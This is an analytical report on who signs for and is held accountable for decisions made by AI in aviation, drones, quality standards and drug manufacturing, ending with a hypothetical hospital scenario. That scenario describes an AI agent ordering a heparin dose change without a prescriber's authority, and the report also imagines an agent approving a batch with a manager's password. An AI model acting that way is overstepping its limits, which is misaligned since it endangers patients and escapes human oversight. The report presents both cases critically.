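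The levels describe who has authority, which isn't the same as who is accountable. The blog reports that at level 2B the human is still predominantly responsible, while at level 3 the AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions. It doesn't mention anyone taking over the human's responsibility. In September, three months after releasing the draft, EASA still listed "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" among the questions authorities might ask applicants about advanced automation. An applicant could name the airline, the manufacturer or a supervisor on the ground. Aviation law has long held the pilot in command responsible, and EASA hasn't yet settled on who would replace the pilot in that role.

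The draft would also allow less scrutiny of some AI if it makes flying safer overall. According to the blog, EASA may lower the required assurance by one level for such a "net safety benefit", but not where failure could be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally counted only the harm a system could do when it fails. Giving credit for lives saved is reasonable and would help systems like Autoland. But the maker would normally have to estimate the benefit before the system has flown much, and the MAX was certified on an optimistic estimate of what would happen in the cockpit.

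### Software that never leaves the ground

AI is already useful for certification paperwork. Ryan reports that one finalist in an EASA competition in September helps engineers work through compliance requirements. A mistake in such a tool's output could end up in an aircraft, even though the tool itself is not on board.

Under EASA's rule of thumb, a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that people can rely on it) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C applies the same principle to conventional tools, so an engineer's check of the output takes the place of approval for the tool.

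*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), for example, describes a tool that uses a language model and past incident reports to suggest what could go wrong. Its developers place it at level 1A because an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any document relevant to certification.

This check works well against false suggestions, since an analyst can reject a scenario that makes no sense, but it doesn't catch scenarios the tool never suggests. If analysts come to treat the list as complete, they are relying on the tool to have missed nothing, which they can't verify by reviewing its outputs. A missing hazard can be worse than a false one, as it was for the MAX. The rule is sound only if "fully" includes looking for hazards the tool left out.

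### The American approach to AI

The FAA is further from having rules specific to AI. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but no requirements, so manufacturers that want to put AI in an aircraft must still meet the existing airworthiness standards. The FAA wants to proceed in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and to draw on standards developed by industry.

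The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA considers learned AI much closer to the software it already certifies, because examiners can test the version that will fly. EASA's proposed ban on learning in service would also let examiners do this. Both agencies want somebody to approve a fixed version and to approve it again when it changes.

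Another of the FAA's principles is to avoid treating AI as a person. That fits the American chain of approvals, in which people and companies hold every certificate and software is always part of the aircraft. But the roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's levels, and section 91.3 still depends on each flight having a pilot in command. For drones, the FAA has proposed giving the pilot's responsibility to the company that operates them.

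## Drones without pilots: moving responsibility from a person to the operator

A drone has no pilot on board to hold final authority over the flight. Since August 2016, Part 107, the FAA's main rule for small commercial drones, has given that authority to a licensed person on the ground, the "remote pilot in command". In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It would move most of the pilot's responsibility to the company that runs the flights, and some drones might fly with nobody watching them. Part 108 was still a proposal in early December 2026.

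### Why the pilot has to see the drone

When the FAA wrote Part 107, it set looser requirements for small drones than for other aircraft. Small drones need no airworthiness certificate, and their pilots take a written exam but no flying test. But as the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) explains, the agency kept the old principle that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft. A remote pilot must therefore keep the drone in view.

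The safety of a Part 107 flight depends heavily on the licensed pilot's eyes and judgment. Under section 107.12, reproduced by Rupprecht Law, an unlicensed person may handle the controls only if a licensed pilot supervises directly and can take over immediately. This works for photographing a roof, but to inspect 40 miles of pipeline, a company must post observers along the route, keep moving the pilot, or ask the FAA for a waiver. Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, describes a pipeline operator managing 20 separate waivers. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the same restriction held back drone flights over flooded highways after Hurricane Helene in 2024.

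A waiver lets a pilot fly a drone beyond their sight, but the pilot remains in command. The pilot then relies on sensors and software to find other aircraft, and being in command means less as one person supervises more drones. If someone oversees 20 drones and each changes course twice an hour, they have a decision to check every 90 seconds on average.

The FAA concluded that these flights don't need a pilot in the usual sense. In passages quoted by the news site DroneXL (2025), it argued that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous, and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention. It proposed moving some responsibilities "from individuals to organizations".

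### The company, the supervisor and the coordinator

The operator, usually a company with a fleet, would take on these responsibilities. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), calls this a "corporate responsibility model", in which the operator has primary responsibility for safety and compliance. The operator would have to train its staff, make sure they are fit for duty, keep records and protect its systems from hackers.

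The company would also have to appoint an operations supervisor, except for recreational flights. According to DroneXL, the FAA would make this person directly responsible for the safety and security of every drone the company flies, and give them final authority over both. An airline captain has similar authority, but only over the one aircraft they are aboard, while the supervisor might be responsible for a hundred drones without directing any of them.

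A flight coordinator would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists this position as a requirement, but DroneXL points out that a drone would need a coordinator only if its maker's operating instructions called for one. If the FAA accepted a design without one, the drone could fly with no human monitoring it. The maker's instructions would also set how many drones one coordinator may watch, though the FAA plans to evaluate each proposal to fly several at once individually. A maker can sell more drones if its customers need fewer staff, so the FAA would need to check the proposed staffing levels carefully.

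Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need an FAA pilot certificate. The company would decide whether a supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise. Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience in the past year with the make and model of drone they oversee. Both roles would require a government security check, which might include fingerprinting.

Coordinators also could not fly the drone by hand. The FAA would require "simplified user interaction", which rules out joysticks, throttles and hobbyists' hand controllers. A coordinator could use a button or touchscreen to order a new altitude, speed or heading, and the software would work out how to carry it out. Coordinators would be on the loop, with less power to intervene than the King Air pilots, who could have disconnected Autoland.

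### Permits, certificates and the maker's declaration

A company would need either a permit or a certificate from the FAA, depending on the risk. Permits would last two years and cover one type of work each. The limits for parcel delivery show the difference:

| Parcel delivery | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Drones active at once | Up to 100 | More than 100 allowed |
| Weight of each, loaded | Up to 55 pounds (25 kg) | Up to 110 pounds (50 kg) |
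| Population below | Up to the third of five density categories | Also the two densest categories |
| Safety management system | Not required | Required |

A safety management system is a company's documented way of finding and controlling its risks. It includes a written safety policy, a process for identifying and reducing hazards, checks that the controls work, and efforts to promote safety among staff. If a delivery company's drones kept losing their radio link near one hospital, the system should lead someone to notice the pattern, find the cause and confirm that the remedy worked. Certificate holders would also need an FAA-accepted training programme and would face closer supervision. The FAA would approve how the company works as well as what it flies, but not individual flights.

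Under both routes, the FAA would have to approve each area of operations. The company would have to specify the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and what the drones would do if they lost contact.

The drone's maker would submit a declaration of compliance instead of obtaining a type certificate. It would test the design against FAA-accepted industry standards and declare that the design met them. The maker would also have to test and inspect each drone it built, collect flight data, and give the FAA access to its facilities and records. The FAA argues that type certification wasn't designed for drones, which carry no people, wear out sooner than other aircraft, and often change in design.

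The declaration is a real sign-off, but it is weaker than a type certificate because the FAA would rely more on the maker's own testing. Lower risk is a fair reason to accept less checking for a small parcel drone over farmland. That reason is weaker for the heaviest drones Part 108 would allow, at up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), although the FAA would restrict where they could fly.

### One change of course

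Suppose a delivery drone is several miles from its base, over a suburb, when a helicopter approaches at the same height. The helicopter broadcasts its position using a system called ADS-B Out. The drone receives the signal, calculates that their paths will cross, and turns left without a command from a person.

Under Part 107 this flight would need a waiver, but the pilot would answer for the turn much as if the drone were overhead. Part 108 would divide the responsibility:

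| Part of the decision | Part 107 today | Part 108 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Making sure the drone is fit to fly | Remote pilot | Maker for the design, operator for upkeep |
| Finding the helicopter | Remote pilot, by eye unless a waiver allows otherwise | Drone's receiver, perhaps with an outside data service |
| Choosing the new path | Remote pilot, even if software suggests or flies it | Software, with the operator responsible for the flight |
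| Stepping in if the turn is wrong | Remote pilot | Flight coordinator, if the drone must have one |
| Safety of the whole operation | Remote pilot | Operator and its operations supervisor |

The coordinator would have little time to act. Part 108 would let drones fly at up to 87 knots. A drone at that speed and a helicopter flying straight towards it at 100 knots would close half a nautical mile in under ten seconds. In that time the coordinator would have to notice the problem among the other flights on the screen, decide that the software was wrong, and order a different heading.

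Drones under Part 108 would often share their routes in advance through automated data services, which the FAA would approve and regulate. An operator could hire such a service or run its own. If our drone turns out of its reserved airspace and hits another company's drone, any of several organisations could be at fault. Our drone's maker may have written bad avoidance software, the data service may have sent the other drone's position late, or the operator may have flown outside the maker's limits. The operator would have to record the flight path and the names of the staff assigned to the flight, and report any accident that caused more than $500 in property damage.

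Those records could identify the coordinator, but the coordinator may have had no realistic chance to stop the turn. The supervisor would answer for it only as one of thousands of manoeuvres by the fleet. The maker, the operator and the FAA would all have approved something beforehand that made the turn possible, but not the turn itself. Aviation already treats MCAS or an autopilot this way, except that an airliner also has a pilot in command for each flight.

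Part 108 would also change whom the FAA can punish. Nearly half a million people have earned a remote pilot certificate (Daleo, 2026, *The Great Drone Debate*), which the FAA can suspend or revoke if the holder breaks the rules. A Part 108 supervisor would have no pilot certificate to lose. The FAA could presumably act against the company's permit or certificate, which would hurt the company far more than losing one pilot. But if the FAA is reluctant to ground a whole fleet over one bad flight, the company could blame the supervisor, appoint another and keep flying.

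### When the helicopter is silent

The example becomes harder if the helicopter isn't broadcasting its position. Some older aircraft have no ADS-B Out, and others, such as police aircraft on certain missions, may lawfully fly with it switched off. Today a drone must give way to all of them. Under Part 108, an aircraft that broadcasts neither ADS-B Out nor a signal from an approved alternative device would generally have to give way to the drone. The drone would still have to give way near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace, and over the most crowded areas.

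CSIS notes that outside that airspace and those crowded areas, drones would not need equipment to detect silent aircraft. The drone in our example might never turn, because it wouldn't know the helicopter was there. The helicopter's pilot would have to spot the drone by eye and avoid it. The FAA also proposes to forbid these drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, and crewed aircraft generally can't receive the separate identification signal that drones send. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that groups representing pilots, balloon operators and agricultural aviators called this a "one-way visibility gap".

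So the FAA would shift part of the drone pilot's old duty to the pilot of another aircraft, who has not agreed to take it on and may not be able to see the drone in time. The agricultural pilots' association (NAAA) says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that the main airline pilots' union and the largest association of private pilots also object to the right-of-way change, weak detection requirements, and relaxed training and oversight.

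Some drone makers argue that it is technically unrealistic to expect drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, even in the few places where the FAA would require it. They say more crewed aircraft should carry equipment that broadcasts their position. Private pilots' groups answer that many old aircraft can't reasonably be fitted with this equipment, and that newcomers to the airspace should be responsible for avoiding collisions.

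The pilots have the better case on detection. As CSIS argues, population density is a sensible measure of the harm a falling drone could do, but a poor guide to whether the drone will meet another aircraft. Crop-dusting planes fly low over nearly empty fields, where the FAA's detection requirements are weakest. Where drones are reasonably likely to meet aircraft that don't broadcast their position, CSIS would require the drones to detect them. It would also encourage more crewed aircraft to broadcast.

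### Drone operators want some of the pilot back

Many drone operators want routine long-distance flights but object to the FAA's proposed rules for them. One complaint is that banning manual control removes a human safeguard and would ground businesses that depend on skilled pilots. This objection is strongest for work such as inspecting a damaged bridge, where a pilot may need to steer around an unmapped cable. It is weaker for a delivery drone avoiding a helicopter miles away, since a pilot would probably react too late.

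DroneXL (2025) also published a counter-proposal that would keep most of Part 108 but add a category for low-risk flights. A licensed remote pilot would be responsible for each of these flights and would fly manually or use simple programmed routes. This would suit small firms but would not help a company that wants one person to watch 30 drones.

DroneUp, a drone company, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. It argues that established jobs such as director of operations and chief pilot have ensured accountability for decades, and that "flight coordinator" is an ambiguous title with weaker standards. Those established jobs also exist inside companies, so DroneUp seems less worried about giving responsibility to an organisation than about letting it fill key posts with people the FAA has never tested. By contrast, Drone U, another training company, supports approving organisations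 instead of certifying each pilot in *Part 108*, but it wants pilots or supervisors to keep a manual override for when systems degrade.

These positions show that the FAA has joined two questions it could answer separately. It could make the company primarily responsible and still require a licensed supervisor, or keep manual control for some drones without making a pilot responsible for every flight. CSIS thinks company responsibility better reflects how corporate drone programmes work, which is probably right for large fleets. Licensing the supervisor would cost such a company little and give the FAA an individual to hold accountable.

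Small firms and public safety agencies also complained to the FAA that safety management systems and company-level approvals would burden them more than they would large operators. Permit holders wouldn't need a full safety management system, which partly answers the complaint, but they would still have to meet many of the other requirements. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and its allies argued that approving every area of operations "effectively becomes another waiver system", and preferred clear criteria that operators could apply themselves. That would save time, but it would remove one of the few outside checks on where the drones will go.

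### Where the rule stands

Congress told the FAA in 2024 to issue a final rule within 16 months of publishing its proposal. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, so the final rule is due by 7 December 2026. The agency has missed an earlier deadline of 2 April 2026 under an executive order. The proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), received 1,025,014 comments, according to its official record. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to ask again about right of way and the devices that make aircraft visible to drones.

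On 10 July the FAA sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. Writing for the helicopter industry's association, Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the text was not public. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review on 3 December, and that the Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

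The final rule may differ from the proposal on any disputed point, including the supervisor's qualifications, the ban on manual control and right of way. Missing the deadline would not put the proposal into force. Until a final rule takes effect, a company flying under Part 107 still needs a licensed remote pilot in command, and a waiver if the drone will leave that pilot's sight.

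## Quality standards: certifying the organisation and releasing the batch

The FAA would require the largest drone operators to have a safety management system, which puts the way a company works under outside approval. Quality standards have made this kind of approval routine in manufacturing. For medicines, a particular person in the EU or a particular department in the United States must also release each batch before it goes on sale.

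### What an auditor certifies

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not issue certificates. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's procedures, interview staff and check a sample of records. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. It usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

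Three of these standards bear on software:

| Standard | Who uses it | What top management must do | What it requires for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Any organisation | Take accountability for the quality system, set its policy and goals, assign roles, review it regularly | Control it like any other part of the work |
| ISO 13485 | Makers of medical devices and their suppliers | Much the same, and appoint a manager to report on the system | Validate software used in the quality system before first use |
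| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Set an AI policy and goals, assign roles, provide resources, review the results | Assess the risks of each AI system and its effects on people |

ISO 9001 is by far the most common quality standard. More than a million organisations use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026* from ANSI, the US standards body. A new edition came out on 16 September 2026, and certified companies have until 30 September 2029 to adopt it, according to ISO 9001 Checklist's *ISO 9001:2026 Revision*. The core requirements are the same, but the final draft put more emphasis on leaders' responsibility, including for ethical behaviour, and strengthened the requirements for managing changes to the quality system, according to *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* from DNV, a certification body.

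If an insurer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering software that decides claims, an auditor has checked that the insurer assessed the software's risks, considered its effects on customers, made people responsible for it and monitors how it performs. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the insurer chooses its own. If the software refuses a valid claim, the auditor has not vouched for that decision or for the software's accuracy. At most, the customer can expect the insurer to have a procedure for finding and fixing the cause.

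The older standards are stricter about individual products. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001 requires records that trace each release to the person who authorised it, and ISO 13485 requires the maker to record that person's identity. A factory certified to ISO 9001 should therefore be able to name the person who released a box of screws. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such requirement for the outputs of an AI system, so a company can be certified to it without naming a person for each decision its software makes.

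These standards are usually voluntary, but ISO 13485 became part of US law on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect. The regulation incorporates the 2016 edition for makers of medical devices. The FDA doesn't require a certificate, and having one doesn't exempt a maker from inspection. For the sepsis alert, a person releases each version of the software but not the individual alerts. The maker has to know who released the version a hospital is running.

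A certifier can also badly misjudge an organisation. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, kept approving its quality system. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, though it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court still found TÜV negligent in 2021. EU device law now requires an unannounced audit at least every five years, which would help against a similar fraud but still leaves nearly all of a company's output unexamined.

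### The Qualified Person

EU medicines law relies on individuals as well as certified organisations. Every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person (QP), usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with a degree and two years' experience in making or testing medicines. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), in force since April 2016, divides the release of a batch into three steps. First, staff check how the factory made and tested the batch. A QP then certifies that the batch complies with GMP and with the medicine's marketing authorisation. The company may move the batch into saleable stock only after the QP has certified it.

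The QP must personally ensure that the manufacturer's licence allows the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in a register. Annex 16 lists 21 further points that the QP must ensure but may delegate, such as that the ingredients came from approved sources, the records are complete, and someone has investigated every deviation from the planned process. The QP may rely on the company's quality system for these points, but must have continuing assurance that it is reliable. If something unexpected happened during manufacture, the QP may still certify the batch if it has been investigated and the batch meets its specifications.

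So the QP does not repeat the work, just as an engineer in responsible charge does not draw every line. A QP who signs for 20,000 vials may never have seen any of them, and depends on dozens of people to report anything that went wrong.

Qualified Persons (QPs) who fail in their duties risk losing their occupation. Directive 2001/83/EC, the law in force in early December 2026, requires member states to enforce those duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and allows them to suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin. National criminal law may add further penalties. The company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine. A reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The Commission's original proposal kept the QP role.

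### The American quality unit

US rules give the job to a "quality control unit", which can be any person or part of the organisation that the firm designates. Under 21 CFR 211.22, the unit approves or rejects ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, and every procedure or specification that affects the drug's quality. Section 211.192 requires it to review and approve the production records before the firm releases a batch. If a batch fails or the records show an unexplained discrepancy, the firm must investigate.

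The unit's staff need suitable education, training or experience, but they don't need a licence, and there is no register of named certifiers. A person's legal risk depends on their authority rather than on whether they signed. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a manager with the power to prevent or correct a violation of food and drug law can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having known about it. A head of quality could face such a charge, and so could a chief executive who had never seen a batch record. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, though prosecutors seldom use the doctrine.

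The European system makes it easier to identify who released a particular batch, while the American system makes it easier to hold an executive accountable for understaffing the quality unit.

### Signatures that software may not use

In the EU, software that helps with these decisions comes under Annex 11 of the GMP guide, which requires manufacturers to validate computerised systems and control changes to them. If software replaces a manual task, quality must not fall. Depending on the risk, manufacturers should also consider an audit trail, an automatic record of who changed or deleted which data. If a technician changes a test result from 94.8% to 95.1%, the trail should keep both figures and the technician's reason. A system used to record certification should allow only QPs to certify a batch, each with an electronic signature.

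In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions for treating an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. A signature that doesn't rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and password. Companies must hold people accountable for actions started under their signatures. Part 11 has its own requirements for validation and audit trails, but since 2003 the FDA has mostly chosen not to enforce them and has relied on the underlying manufacturing rules.

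Part 11 allows only the genuine owner to use an electronic signature made with a user name and password, so a quality manager cannot authorise software to use one on the manager's behalf. This holds even though Part 11 defines an electronic signature as a mark that an individual has executed, adopted or "authorized". If an AI agent logs in with the manager's password and approves a batch, the result is closer to a forgery than a delegated signature.

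### The draft Annex 22

Annex 11 dates from 2011, and European Pharmaceutical Review notes that it was not written with machine learning in mind. On 7 July 2025, European regulators published a draft companion to it covering AI, along with revised drafts of Annex 11 and the documentation chapter. EU inspectors drafted all three with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025).

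The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models that learned from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow a model in these critical uses only if it is static (it doesn't learn while in use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). A camera system trained on pictures of cracked vials could qualify if its developers froze it so that it no longer learned from the vials it inspected. The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. A language model could still do less critical work, such as drafting training material, if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that its output suited the purpose.

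Before a permitted model is tested, an expert in the manufacturing process must take responsibility for describing its intended use and setting the standard it must reach. The expert may not set that standard below what the existing process already achieves. If human inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, the camera system must catch at least 92%, so the company must first measure how many its inspectors catch. The test data must be new to the model. During testing, the system should record which features led to each decision, so that reviewers can check whether it rejected a vial because of a crack or a reflection. Once the model is in use, the company must assess whether any change, even one to the vials, requires a new test.

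The draft treats human review as something to measure. Where a model only advises an operator, and "the effort to test such model has been diminished", the company must write the operator's responsibility into the intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. In critical cases, the operator may have to review or test every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by a compliance consultant, describes this as accepting less testing in exchange for documenting and monitoring the human. The draft is more demanding than most of the state laws on insurance denials, which require a reviewer but not a check on whether the reviewer catches mistakes.

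The column also shows how careful review can fail. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations, and the quality team approved each rating. A few months later, every rating from one site turned out to be medium or low, though some should have been high. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the model gave low scores when words such as "sterile" were missing. This is one consultant's account of one client, but the mechanism is plausible. Each rating looked reasonable alone, and the reviewers saw them one at a time. Monitoring whether inputs still resemble those the company tested, as the draft requires, would have been more likely to expose the problem than adding another reviewer.

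Manufacturers have objected most to the exclusion of language models. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, many respondents to the consultation wanted rules based on risk and intended use instead of a ban on particular technologies. They have a point about determinism, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a developer can configure some language models to repeat their answers without making them more reliable. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives better grounds for caution. Nobody outside the developer knows what data a language model was trained on, so a factory can't prove that the model hasn't already seen its test cases. The model's explanations come after the fact, and its probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true. If regulators drop the ban but keep the tests, language models will struggle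 to pass them.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the exclusion. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear about possible safeguards, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and hoped to finish by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the new publication date. Annex 22 was still a draft in November. The result may also influence American practice, since two FDA staff serve on the drafting group, according to ISPE, a professional body for pharmaceutical engineers.

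### The AI agent that left out a requirement

The FDA has no counterpart to the draft annex for drug factories, but it has applied its existing rules to a company that used AI agents. In October 2025 it inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company whose homeopathic drugs included products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's warning letter of 2 April to the company's owner, reports that the company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

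The firm had also sold drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product meeting its specifications. When investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent, in the letter's words, "never told you it was required".

According to the FDA, the firm should have reviewed the AI's documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules. Not doing so violated section 211.22(c), under which the quality unit approves procedures and specifications. The firm had already stopped making drugs. If it resumes production and uses AI for such work, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The agency also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant. A company that ignores a warning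 letter risks seizure of its products or a court injunction.

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. The earlier ones concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). The FDA still allows manufacturers to use AI for this work (DLA Piper, *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing*, 2026).

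The case is less informative about AI than the headlines suggested. Investigators also found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes or having its quality unit review the batch records. A firm with these problems would probably have broken the rules with a different drafting tool or without one.

Requiring a person to review AI-written procedures may not catch omissions. A reviewer can correct a wrong temperature, but will notice that process validation is missing only if they already know that the law requires it. An analyst checking an AI's list of aviation hazards has the same difficulty. The duty to review protects patients only if the reviewer knows what an adequate document must contain.

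Still, this is the firmest demand for human approval that any US agency discussed so far has made for AI agents, and it is much firmer than the OCC's suggestions to banks. A warning letter applies existing law to one firm, but the sections it cites bind every drug manufacturer.

### Software that releases batches by itself

Suppose a factory fills vials with an injectable drug, 20,000 to a batch. Its software collects the laboratory results, compares them with the limits and checks that no deviations remain open. If everything passes, the software changes the batch's status from "quarantine" to "released" without anyone at the factory having looked at the results, and the warehouse ships the vials that night.

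The rules allow software to do much of this, but not all of it:

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compare results with the limits | Validated software | Validated software |
| Judge whether an unexpected event harmed the batch | Trained staff, with the QP responsible | Quality unit |
| Approve the batch | QP, by signature | Quality unit |
| Move approved stock to the warehouse | Software | Software |

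In the EU the factory would be breaking the law, however simple or well tested the software was. The QP has to certify that each batch complies. A standing instruction to release whatever passes would almost certainly not meet this requirement, because the QP cannot know in March that a batch made in June will comply.

American rules are a little less clear. Part 211 doesn't require a named person to sign each release, and a company could argue that its quality unit acts through software that the unit approved. But the unit must review and approve the records of each batch. Where automated equipment carries out a significant production step, the record must also identify a person who checked that step. After the Purolea letter, a company would have little hope of defending release by an AI agent. It would have a somewhat better case for release by a fixed set of rules, though the safer reading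 is that a person in the unit must still approve the batch.

If the company ran the system anyway, nobody would have signed for the batch. An engineer would have signed the validation report, laboratory staff the test results, and the quality unit the limits and the release procedure.

A batch can pass every test and still be dangerous. A sterility test destroys the vials it examines, so laboratories typically test only about 20. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.999^20, or about 98%. How the factory made the batch is better evidence. For example, the clean air supply might fail for four minutes during filling, and a technician might note it only in the maintenance log, which the release software doesn't read. A Qualified Person (QP) who reviews only the data on the software's screen adds little to the check, because they will miss the failure too.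 They might learn of it by asking the filling team what happened that day.

A safer design would let the software hold a batch but leave release to a person. A wrongly held batch costs money and may delay treatment, but somebody can release it the next day. The company may not be able to recall a wrongly released vial before a nurse injects it.

Drug makers can have a person approve every batch because each signature covers many vials. At half an hour per batch of 20,000 vials, one QP could certify 12 batches, or 240,000 vials, in six hours. That is about a tenth of a second per vial, much less than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial. It is defensible because the vials in a batch share the same ingredients, equipment and air, so evidence about how the factory made the batch applies to all of them. Insurance claims and supplier payments don't share a history in this way, so each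 of 20,000 could be wrong for a different reason.

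## One AI agent traced through every regime, and the decisions nobody signs for

Each sign-off regime covers one kind of work, but a single AI agent can do several kinds in one night. The table compares the regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | What brings software in | What the signature covers | Who signs | On what evidence | When the software changes | If the signature was wrong |
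|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal (US states) | Use in sealed plans or reports | One document | Licensed engineer | Direct control of the work | Each new document needs a seal | Discipline by the licensing board |
| Court filings (US Rule 11) | Use in a paper presented to a court | One document | Lawyer, or a party without one | Reasonable inquiry | Each new paper needs a signature | Sanctions |
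| Bank models (US) | Complex method that produces estimates; agents excluded | One model, if the bank requires approval | Whoever the bank chooses | Validation, usually before use | Bank decides whether to validate again | Action only for unsafe or unlawful practice |
| Senior managers (UK banks) | Use in a manager's part of the business | Part of a business | Named senior manager | Reasonable steps | Manager still answers | Action against the manager |
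| Medical devices (US) | Medical intended use, unless a professional can check the advice | A product | Maker, with FDA clearance or approval for riskier devices | Safety and effectiveness data | New clearance, or a change plan authorised earlier | Recall, court action |
| Prescriptions (US) | Drafting or issuing an order | One patient's drug; in later phases of Utah's pilots, a protocol | Licensed practitioner | Clinical judgment | Each order needs a prescriber | Licensing board, which Utah has partly waived |
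| Insurance denials (California) | Use in refusing care on medical grounds | One denial | Licensed professional | Patient's own history | Each denial needs a decision | Fine for the insurer |
| Crewed aircraft (US) | Being part of the aircraft | Design, then each aircraft, repair and flight | Maker, FAA, mechanic, pilot | Traceable requirements and tests | Maker gets the new design approved | Grounding, loss of certificate |
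| Drones beyond sight (US, proposed) | Flying the drone | Design and the company's operation | Maker and FAA; a supervisor answers for operations | Tests against accepted standards | Awaits the final rule | Action against the company's permit |
| ISO quality standards | Use by a certified organisation | An organisation's process | Certification body | Interviews and sampled records | Company controls changes; yearly audit | Loss of certificate |
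| Medicine batches (EU, US) | Use in making or testing drugs | One batch | Qualified Person (EU), quality unit (US) | Batch records | Company validates again | Suspension (EU), seizure or injunction (US) |

Apart from the exclusion in the bank guidance, these regimes apply according to what the software is part of, what its maker intends it for, or what it helps to produce, not whether it is an AI agent. The same agent can therefore fall under several regimes in one hour and none in the next.

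### One night at a hospital group

Suppose an American hospital group runs an air ambulance and a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs that manufacturers don't supply in the form needed. The group buys a general-purpose AI agent, the kind offices use for email and paperwork, and connects it to the group's patient records, payment, pharmacy and maintenance systems. An administrator tells the agent to clear the night's backlog and avoid delays.

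At 1:10 a.m. a blood test shows that a patient on heparin, a drug that prevents clots, is clotting too slowly. The agent orders the infusion lowered from 1,200 to 900 units an hour. A nurse sees the new order, assumes a doctor wrote it, and resets the pump.

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients may give drugs only on the order of an authorised practitioner, who has to sign it. Many hospitals let nurses adjust heparin within limits under a protocol that the medical staff approved beforehand, but such a protocol authorises a nurse, not a program with access to the chart. The agent's order therefore lacks a required signature. Device law may also apply, since software that changes a dose is probably a medical device if its maker intends it to do that. This agent's maker declared no medical purpose, so nobody has shown the FDA that it can adjust heparin safely.

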